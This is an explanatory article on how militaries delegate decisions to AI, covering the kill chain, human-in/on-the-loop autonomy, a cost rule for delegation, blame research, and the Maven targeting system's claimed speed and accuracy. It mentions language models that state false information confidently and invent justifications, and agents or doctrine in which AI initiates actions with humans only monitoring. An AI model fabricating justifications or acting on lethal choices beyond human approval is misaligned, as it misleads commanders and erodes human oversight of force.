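# What militaries will delegate to AI, from strategic analysis to lethal targeting, and how procurement affects whether the systems can be trusted

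## What does it mean for a military to hand a decision to a machine?

Military artificial intelligence is software that takes over work analysts, planners and weapon crews used to do. It searches drone video, estimates what an enemy will do next, proposes what to attack and, in some weapons, carries out the attack. The United States, Israel, Ukraine, Russia, China and Britain all use or are developing it. Much of the vocabulary is American because the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025) publishes a lot about its rules, budgets and contracts.

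To delegate a decision is to let someone or something else make it. Armies routinely delegate decisions to people, as when a general sets the aim of an attack and lets a captain choose the route. With machines, the word covers very different arrangements, from a program that highlights a vehicle on a screen to a weapon that picks its own target. People arguing publicly about "killer robots" often fail to distinguish between them.

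### The kill chain

Soldiers break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The wording goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The sequence is colloquially called the kill chain, although The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* applies the same steps to nonlethal action such as an airdrop.

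The US armed forces' joint doctrine on targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists the inputs and required outputs of each step. Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck on a road behind enemy lines. To *find* the truck is to detect it and decide whether it deserves a closer look. Its cargo is still unknown. Staff can pursue it at once, pass it to a slower process for planned targets, keep watching, or drop it, and if it turns out to be an ambulance they can enter it on a no-strike list. To *fix* it, the crew turn their sensors on the truck until they have a positive identification, a position precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the chance to strike will last, such as twelve minutes before the truck reaches a tunnel. To *track* it is to keep it in view during that time. If the drone loses it behind a wood, the crew will probably have to fix it again, and may have to find it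 again.

In the *target* step, someone decides whether to attack. Staff check the truck against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, match a weapon to the truck and clear other aircraft out of the way. A person with the authority then approves or refuses the attack. In the *engage* step, a crew must receive and understand the order. They keep checking what is in front of them during the attack, since a bus may have pulled up beside the truck. The *assess* step is to establish whether the weapon hit and roughly what damage it did. A confirmed miss can lead to a second strike.

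The steps can overlap. An aircraft that carries both a camera and a missile may carry out all six by itself, with a much shorter approval than the full procedure. Some attacks begin with a list of proposed targets rather than a chance sighting. Staffs build these lists ahead of time, and the commander approves, rejects or changes them. Proposing a target for such a list, like proposing the truck, is target nomination, and it comes before any approval.

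### Tactical, operational, strategic

Whether to hit this truck is a tactical decision. It concerns one target and a few people, and it is over in minutes. Somebody above the drone crew has already made the operational decision that trucks on this road are worth the missiles, perhaps because a week without ammunition would stall an enemy offensive. Operational commanders arrange many separate actions into a campaign. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, an April 2025 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, focuses mainly on these commanders because they must combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death choices.

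Political leaders and the most senior officers make strategic decisions, such as whether to fight and whether to strike the enemy's own territory. Strategic analysis is the staff work that informs these decisions, including estimates of how the enemy would respond. An error in this analysis can do great harm indirectly, by sending hundreds of drone crews to look for the wrong thing or by starting a war that tactical skill will not win.

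### Four degrees of delegation

A machine can take a smaller or larger part at any level and at any step of the kill chain. Distinguishing four degrees of involvement is enough for most purposes.

| Degree | What happens to the truck | What the person does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | Software marks a vehicle on the video and labels it a probable military truck | Judges what it is and what to do | Decision support |
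| The machine recommends | Software ranks the truck on a target list and proposes an aircraft and a weapon | Approves, changes or rejects the proposal | Decision support, human in the loop |
| The machine acts unless stopped | A weapon selects the truck and begins the attack | Watches and can call it off | Human on the loop |
| The machine acts alone | A weapon searches a stretch of road and attacks a truck that fits its instructions | Chose the place and time beforehand | Human out of the loop |

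A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how one might work in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo. Analysts ask for targets in an area, and the system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options using only aircraft already overhead. The available weapon has a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the risk to bystanders against the risk of losing the target.

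The "loop" is the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. A human is "in the loop" if a person must start each action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons matches these phrases to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have neither.

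Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a missile that steers itself is still semi-autonomous if an operator chose the specific tank or formation of tanks it is chasing. If the operator sends it after any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects the target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons whose operator could intervene but does not need to, so both of the lower rows in the table count as autonomous.

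The same product can fit in more than one place in the table. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", since the aircraft can fly the whole mission by itself while a person supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every target, which puts a human "in the loop". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, uses the case to argue that autonomy depends on a military's choices as much as on engineering. It also warns that contractors will tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

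The same goes for software with no weapon attached. One headquarters may treat a ranked target list as a set of leads and have analysts rebuild the case for each entry from the original images. A busier headquarters with the same program may approve the list as it stands. CSET recommends that commanders decide when and where their forces may use decision support, and that those forces be ready to change the software's settings as conditions and the tolerance for risk change. An observer who knows that an army owns a program, but not the army's orders, settings and workload, can tell little about what it has delegated.

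### Who decides on paper, and who decides in fact

Formal delegation gives a machine the authority to act, while in effective delegation a person keeps that authority but in practice accepts what the machine proposes. A headquarters that approves the software's list unchanged is delegating in the second sense, because an officer still officially decides each case.

Economists have drawn the same distinction for companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and modeled a superior and a subordinate choosing a project. With probability *E*, the superior learns enough to judge the options, and with probability *e*, the subordinate does. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal. The subordinate therefore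 decides in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, even though she could always overrule him.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the superior is an officer and the subordinate is a program. The officer has time to examine only one nomination in five properly, so *E* is 0.2, and the program always has something to propose, so *e* is 1. The program then settles 80 percent of the cases, though the officer signs all of them. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor gullible. In the model, a poorly informed superior does best to approve if her subordinate's aims overlap enough with hers, because her own guess would probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common in war.

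The analogy has an important limit, because software may propose something even when it has learned nothing. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and proposes nothing, so any proposal is a reason for some trust. CSET warns that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can present false information with confidence and invent justifications for it. An officer who approves such output because "it must have something to go on" may be approving a proposal that has no basis.

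Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise another problem, which more time for checking would only partly solve. By the time a person formally authorizes force, the system has already determined which targets appear, in what order, and with which options. An officer can carefully examine the truck at the top of the list and still not know what the software left off.

### How a system reaches soldiers

In the standard American sequence, a military service writes a requirement describing what it needs, publishes a solicitation inviting offers, and makes an award to a supplier. Testers check whether the product works. An official must grant an authority to operate, the security approval that software needs before it may run on a military network. A system that lasts becomes a program of record, with its own continuing line in the defense budget. The traditional version is slow. The Naval Postgraduate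 School (2026) describes officials spending years writing requirements, trying to predict needs two decades ahead, and then making a winner-take-all award. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports that security review alone took some vendors six to eight months or longer before the Army opened a platform in October 2026 to automate much of the work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already directed the Pentagon's components in March 2025 to use a faster pathway for software (Albon, 2025, *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo*). The order of the steps can vary, and troops may be using a prototype well before it becomes a program of record.

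The American combatant commands run military operations and are the main users of what the services buy. There are eleven, each responsible for a part of the world or a specific task. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced another on September 30, 2026, an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems. It was still only a concept in October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, which adds that the president can create the command himself but must notify Congress, and that the Senate must confirm its four-star commander.

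The Pentagon's central AI office has changed its name, which makes recent documents confusing. The Pentagon formed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in late 2021 by merging several older organizations, and in August 2025 placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering (MeriTalk, *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*). It became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) explains that the new wording marks no technical milestone and changes no existing regulation. The office oversees the Maven Smart System, the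 Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence. Vincent also found that the office's redesigned website named only two officials, and that spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing, in which ordinary users try a system under realistic combat conditions, as opposed to a vendor's demonstration. Congress authorizes and funds purchases, typically through two annual laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement outlines. Congress also requires information about autonomous weapons, including a yearly report through 2029 on those the United States has approved and deployed.

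Delegation is closely tied to purchasing. The officer who can examine only one nomination in five relies, for the other four, on what the buyer required and what testers found before she received the software. Two questions therefore need to be answered together: which decisions armed forces hand to machines, officially or in practice, and whether the systems they buy deserve to be trusted with those decisions.

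## Why are some military functions easier to delegate than others?

An air-defense crew may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming rocket, which is too little time to get a colonel's permission before it lands. A government considering a war usually has weeks and loses little by taking another day to decide.

The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, gives six reasons for using autonomous systems: urgency, large or varied data, unreliable communications, complicated coordination, danger to the crew, and missions too long for people to sustain. Unreliable communications matter most for drones and other unmanned vehicles. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, most of these vehicles need a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut.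 When that happens, only the vehicle itself can make decisions.

These are all benefits of delegation. *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth, although the board's study does warn of "high-regret outcomes" that commercial designers rarely plan for. A fuller list would include how much harm one error by the machine does, whether anyone can undo it, how soon anyone notices, and who takes the blame. An analyst can correct a misspelled village name the next morning, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

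### A rule, for illustration

One inequality can hold most of these features. It is an illustration, and no defense ministry is known to use it. Officials delegate a decision when

*p_m*(*C* + *B*) < *p_h*·*C* + *D*

Here *p_m* is the machine's chance of error and *p_h* is the human's. *C* is the harm an error does, *B* is the extra blame officials bear when a machine errs, and *D* is the loss from waiting for a person. The left side is the expected loss from delegating, since a machine's error brings both harm and extra blame. The right side is the expected loss from keeping a person. It includes the whole of *D* because the delay causes that loss even when the person gets the answer right.

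Urgency raises *D*. So does a broken link, since the whole mission may fail while the drone waits for an operator who cannot reach it. Too much data raises *D* because unread material piles up, and raises *p_h* because tired analysts miss things. If someone can quickly notice and reverse an error, *C* is smaller.

The table applies the rule to four decisions, using invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm.

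| Decision | *p_m* | *p_h* | *C* | *B* | *D* | Cost of delegating | Cost of keeping a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming rocket | 2% | 1% | 100 | 100 | 50 | 4 | 51 | Delegate |
| Draft an intelligence summary | 10% | 8% | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | Delegate |
| Strike a building | 4% | 5% | 100 | 200 | 1 | 12 | 6 | Keep |
| Start a war | 25% | 20% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 20,100 | Keep |

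In the rocket case, the machine errs twice as often as the crew, perhaps by firing at a friendly aircraft, but delegating still does far less harm because waiting for the crew is so dangerous. The crew would keep the decision only if the harm from waiting were below 3. Air defenses such as the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome have long offered fully automatic modes.

For the summary, the machine is again less accurate than the analyst, but a mistake does so little harm that the time saved outweighs it. If *C* were above 5, the analyst would keep the task.

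Whether to delegate the strike on the building depends on *B*, the added blame for a machine's mistake. The machine is slightly more accurate than the officer, so without *B* the expected loss is 4 if the machine decides and 6 if she does. If *B* is above 50, delegating becomes the worse choice. A minister who could survive an inquiry into an officer's mistake might not survive one if a computer had chosen the building.

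When the decision is whether to start a war, the stakes are so large that delay hardly matters, and the case for delegating depends on the machine's error rate. A government would have to believe that the rate was below about 17 percent, but it has no good way to find out. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) points out that AI needs many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. The 20 percent error rate for humans would also be a guess. Many people would object to a machine starting a war even if it had an excellent record, because they think citizens are owed a decision by someone they can remove from office. *B* can include the political damage from that objection, but not whether the objection is right.

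The rule also treats its variables as independent, which they probably are not. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, argues that current AI models are most fragile in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. Operators in those conditions are also most prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. If so, *p_m* tends to rise along with *D*. The rocket case can tolerate some increase in *p_m*, because the rule favors delegating until the machine errs about a quarter of the time. The margin may be much smaller for a drone that has lost its operator above a road full of buses.

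### Who takes the blame?

The building case assumes that officials suffer more for a machine's mistake than for a person's. The experiments reviewed in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) only partly support this. In one study, people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally for bail decisions, but other work suggests that people may forgive a human but not a machine for the same action. People also blame autonomous systems more than those that rely on human input.

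People who blame an AI do not necessarily blame its owners, however. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment with stories based on publicized AI failures. Readers judged the AI more harshly when a story contained a moral violation, but they thought no worse of the people who had built, owned or used it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants still held developers causally responsible when an AI played the leading part. Adding a developer to the story also lowered ratings of the human user's causal responsibility.

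So *B* might be negative for a ministry that can blame the software or the company that sold it. With *B* at −50 in the building case, officials would be better off delegating until the machine erred 12 percent of the time, more than double the officer's 5 percent. But the participants in these experiments were reading short stories, so the results cannot show whom a parliamentary inquiry, with bereaved families in the room, would blame after a real strike.

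Officials can also avoid the question by having an officer sign every nomination. If she approves them unread, the ministry has effectively delegated the decision to the machine, which works nearly as fast as it would without her, and she takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human operator bears an excessive share of responsibility. For strikes on buildings, the rule therefore makes it more tempting to keep human control on paper while delegating in practice than to choose either honest alternative.

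### Does cheap prediction make human judgment more valuable?

For every figure in the table's *C* column, someone had to decide what counts as harm and how much it counts. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), an article in *International Security*, starts from this point. Avi Goldfarb studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay is a scholar of international relations and a former naval intelligence officer.

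Goldfarb and Lindsay separate prediction from judgment. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data at hand, such as estimating that a truck probably carries ammunition. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as whether destroying the truck justifies a risk to two bystanders. They argue that as machines make prediction easier, the good data and clear human judgment needed to use it become more valuable. Both are scarce in war, so they expect AI to make people more important there.

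An earlier version of the argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military work by whether data are plentiful and whether people can define the judgment clearly. Logistics has good data and clear goals, so machines have the advantage. Strategy and command have neither, so people keep the advantage. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but difficult judgments, so people can use machines but must guide and audit them. The remaining combination, clear instructions with poor data, leads to targeting errors, in which a weapon may fire on civilians or friendly troops.

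An officer can decide in advance that an air-defense battery should destroy anything falling toward a town, and that one decision covers thousands of launches. She cannot make a single decision for all buildings, because the value of the target and the risk to people nearby vary from case to case. Error rates can also change. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy to respond to good prediction with new tactics or poisoned data, so the error rate (*p_m*) that testers measured last year may be too low today.

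At the time of Goldfarb's earlier work, most military AI labeled images or produced scores. Language models can now draft recommendations that include judgments, for example that a commander should strike the bridge before the barracks because the risk to civilians is acceptable. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) revises the earlier economics and distinguishes "opportunity judgment", which is spotting something worth improving, from "payoff judgment", which is knowing which action fits a given situation. In its model, a better tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable, but makes payoff judgment more valuable only if it does not reduce the person's own effort too much. Generative AI supplies aspects of both kinds of judgment.

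In their example, a doctor using diagnostic software puts less effort into each diagnosis, yet accuracy improves because the software more than makes up the difference. An intelligence officer who relaxes in the same way takes a bigger risk, since an enemy may be trying to fool the software. Goldfarb has also narrowed what counts as judgment. In an interview published by empiricrafting, he treated recognizing what kind of problem one faces as another form of prediction, though he conceded that deciding how much to prepare for rare shocks may remain a human role. On that view, much of what officers call judgment would be work for machines.

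The philosopher Jovana Davidovic objects more directly in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). She imagines a commander who tells an agent (a language model that can plan and use tools) that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. The agent chooses which sensors to use, weighs conflicting reports, and decides how much confidence is enough and when to come back to a person. Her test is whether human judgment would be among the main reasons for hitting one target rather than another. If the choice rests mainly on the agent's interpretation, she argues, the approving officer's judgment has no real effect. She says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using agents this way, but the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

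In a March 2026 article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), after US forces had used Anthropic's language model Claude with the Maven system in Iran, Lindsay repeated his argument that military AI makes people more important. He wrote that AI systems intrinsically lack the preferences, values and commitments that people have. He also suspects that lax Israeli rules of engagement contributed more than automation bias to excessive civilian deaths in Gaza.

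He is right that someone has to set those rules and that a machine's draft does not carry a commander's authority. But software without values of its own can still write a sentence that ranks one risk to life above another, and an officer who has to approve forty such sentences in a morning may adopt the ranking without noticing it. Armies can therefore use human judgment less even as it becomes more valuable. The economic argument gives them a reason to invest in more of it, but does not show that they will.

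### Analysis before attack

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study already treated analysis and attack differently. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the board called for autonomous surveillance analysis, interpretation and option generation, partly to shorten the 24 hours it took to prepare and distribute orders for air strikes. It made no specific recommendation on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive operations.

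Summarizing is easy to delegate to AI because a summary does little harm by itself, brings officials almost no blame, and would draw few protests. CSIS complains that readers still apply the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to drones and munitions rather than to the software that directs them. Similarly, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that public debate concentrates on lethal autonomy and risks overlooking language models in strategic decision-making. Analytical tools can also arrive as ordinary office software. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that AI becomes normal as it spreads through office and mission systems, and may sacrifice human consideration for speed.

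A *C* of 2 assumes that no later decision relies on the summary. If one wrong summary in 500 contributes to a decision that does 5,000 units of harm, the average harm of a wrong summary rises by 10, from 2 to 12. The expected loss is then 1.20 from delegating and 1.06 from keeping the analyst, so the rule now favors keeping the analyst. An official who approves the software by considering one summary at a time will still use 2 for *C*.

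Errors in analysis are also harder to find. A missile that hits the wrong house leaves rubble and witnesses, and the kill chain ends with a step for checking the result, but a wrong estimate of an enemy's intentions may leave no evidence. If a general gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or been unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) explains that we can tell the two apart only by checking a large number of such estimates. That is hard to do in national security because important events are rare, officials seldom state explicit odds, and governments often classify the judgments that matter most.

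The study avoided this problem by surveying 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements were true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true just 57 percent of the time. A machine might well do better. But the surveys captured quick intuitions, and the article also cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which were underconfident. If researchers cannot agree on whether human analysts are overconfident or underconfident, a buyer will struggle to show that software errs less.

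Sometimes an earlier error in analysis is not discovered until the attack. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). US forces were using Maven to identify priority targets in that campaign, but public evidence does not establish whether it played any part in this strike, or what part. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* recounts that people were in the loop, but nobody checked the old data against the latest satellite images.

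## How much of choosing targets do machines already do?

For the United States, most of the public evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, software that American commands use to collect intelligence, pick targets and match weapons to them. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds it. Many of the models that search its images come from Project Maven, a wider Pentagon program that began in 2017. People often call both Maven, but a figure for one may not hold for the other.

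### From a video feed to an approved strike

Suppose a drone's camera picks up the truck behind enemy lines again, this time with Maven running at headquarters. Maven takes in the video along with satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024, and that the number has since grown. The guide, published in June 2026, relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

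Computer vision software, which has learned to recognize objects from labeled pictures, finds a truck and draws a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst then has to check that the software has identified the object correctly.

Maven also puts the truck on a map with its other data about the place, perhaps a radio call from nearby and the position of the closest friendly unit. This step may save the most work, because analysts used to consult several separate systems, and some worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

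A user who thinks the truck is worth attacking selects it, which makes it a nomination. The software can also suggest a target before a user selects one. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 test at an Army base in North Carolina, in which a program instructed to suggest targets scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. After they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

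In Maven, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or artillery that could hit the target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike request then goes up the chain of command. The same software links the analysts, the officers who choose targets, the firing units, and the analysts who examine the damage afterward, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system.

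So a person checks the label, selects the target, chooses a weapon and approves the attack. How much human judgment each step involves depends on how long the person looks. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quotes an officer who remembered rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### What language models add

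Computer vision can detect a truck in an image, but it cannot read a captured document or suggest why trucks have started using a particular road. Language models let Maven's users ask such questions in ordinary English and search documents they have uploaded. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. He said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

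CSIS repeats an anonymous NGA official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. It cites no test to support the estimate and doesn't define speed. The language model used has been Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over limits on its use has put its continued use in doubt.

Proposing a course of action, unlike labeling an object, involves some of the judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to keep. Little public evidence shows how often officers have followed such proposals in a real war. Much of what outsiders know comes from Palantir's own demonstrations, including one from 2023 that showed features the company was still planning.

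### From drone video to the war in Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven because it had too few analysts. Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Some footage went unwatched. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017 after a demonstration of a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. A startup had trained the model for $120,000.

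The first versions did badly. Kraus recounts that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later saw some value in it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human observer had missed. Google, an early supplier, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir's prototype eventually became the Maven Smart System, and in 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether it could help directly with targeting.

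After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukrainian forces. It passed along 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. The Americans called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. In practice they were close to target nominations, since American soldiers and software proposed them and Ukrainians did the firing.

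Maven then spread to every US service, and NATO bought a version in 2025. US forces reportedly used it in the capture of Venezuela's president in early 2026 and, from February 28, in the campaign against Iran. In a March letter that Reuters reviewed and Newsmax reported, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September.

### What the headline figures measure

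*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He had made a stronger claim in his statement to Congress in May, that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled" the strikes. But 13,000 is roughly the total for the whole campaign. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on April 8 that the joint force had struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days (The Washington Times, 2026).

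The figure therefore seems to count everything US forces hit while Maven was running. It does not show how many of those targets the software found, how many were on lists that people had drawn up before the war, or how many strikes went wrong, as the one on the school in Minab did. The first day's total of more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven, is better evidence of speed, but it must also reflect how many aircraft and missiles were ready. Al-Monitor (2026) assumed that the software had played a central role in the war, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with the outlet.

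Stanley also told Congress that the time needed for targeting had shrunk "from days into seconds", and that synchronizing targeting across Central Command's region had gone from taking weeks to taking hours. The two figures may describe different stages of the work, but he did not define either measure.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. Many of them may never handle a target, because the software also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The total counts supply officers as well as targeting officers, so it shows how widely the Pentagon has adopted Maven but is a poor measure of how much targeting the software does.

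The claim that about 20 people can do the targeting work of 2,000 goes back at least to Probasco. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She reported that the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, repeated the comparison the next year, saying the corps had matched and even exceeded the older cell (Whitworth 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

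This claim is about labor saved in exercises. Neither account gives how many targets each cell processed per hour or how many it got wrong, and practice targets do not hide among civilians. The count of 20 also covers only the cell itself, not the people at the 21 or more companies that were helping to develop the software.

The claim that Maven generates 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour has a weaker basis. Tom's Hardware attributes it to Whitworth's remarks at a Palantir event in March 2026, but earlier first-hand statements describe a goal. Probasco wrote in 2024 that Army leaders *hoped* units would make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, and Whitworth still called this a "new vision" in May 2025. Both included decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Unless Whitworth announced a new measurement in March, people are reporting a goal for soldiers using the software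 as something the software has already achieved.

To meet the goal, 20 people sharing 1,000 decisions equally and doing nothing else for an hour would each have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to rule out a tractor as a target, but it is little time to establish that a building is a barracks.

### How often is the software right?

Speed, staffing and user numbers don't measure accuracy, and the public evidence on accuracy is limited and old. Bloomberg published figures in 2024, which the Kyiv Independent repeated, showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven's AI about 60 percent. In snow, the AI's rate fell to 30 percent. Soldiers also told Probasco's team that an algorithm had performed worse when the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve it, but the regular development cycle took 90 days, more than twice as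 long as the strike campaign in Iran.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 percent for the earliest version a week after combat trials began, while Kraus reports that more than half of its early detections were wrong. The two figures may concern different places and dates, but both could be true of the same software because they measure different things.

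Suppose a video shows 1,000 objects, of which 100 are vehicles, and the software classifies 80 percent of both the vehicles and the other objects correctly. It marks 80 of the vehicles, but it also wrongly marks 180 of the 900 other objects, such as sheds and boulders. Although the software classified 80 percent of all the objects correctly, 69 percent of those it marked as vehicles (180 of 260) are not vehicles.

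A commander therefore needs to know what share of the software's boxes are wrong and what share of real targets have no box. An analyst can catch a wrong box by looking at it, but a missing one is harder to catch because nothing prompts her to look. If the software finds only 30 percent of tanks in snow, it will leave 70 out of every 100 unmarked.

Officials have been more positive, without giving figures. In a speech to an annual conference in May 2024, which the NGA published, Whitworth said Maven's benefits included accuracy that would "meet or exceed" human performance. He also said the agency was working to reduce misidentification, including cases where a false detection leads analysts to see what they expect. At the same conference a year later, he said nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best way to judge the year was by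 how quickly the models ran.

The models have probably improved a lot since 2024. CSIS reports that Maven as a whole has improved a lot "by all accounts", and argues that it can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Its guide gives no accuracy figures to support that, and if the error rate stays the same, a faster process produces more errors per day.

### A doctrine for machines that act first

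In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it or releasing the text. The latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition and described it in June, in an article that NDTV republished.

A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is usually described as a shift from having a human in the loop to having a human on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

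The document also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The document acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

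When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The doctrine's meaning also depends on what counts as an "action", since an AI could initiate one by turning a drone's camera toward a truck or by firing a missile. The passages Bloomberg quotes do not make clear which kind is meant.

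"Select" is just as vague. The Pentagon's statement fits the public descriptions of Maven if the word means making the final choice. But if it includes narrowing five hundred trucks to the ten an officer sees, software already does part of the selecting.

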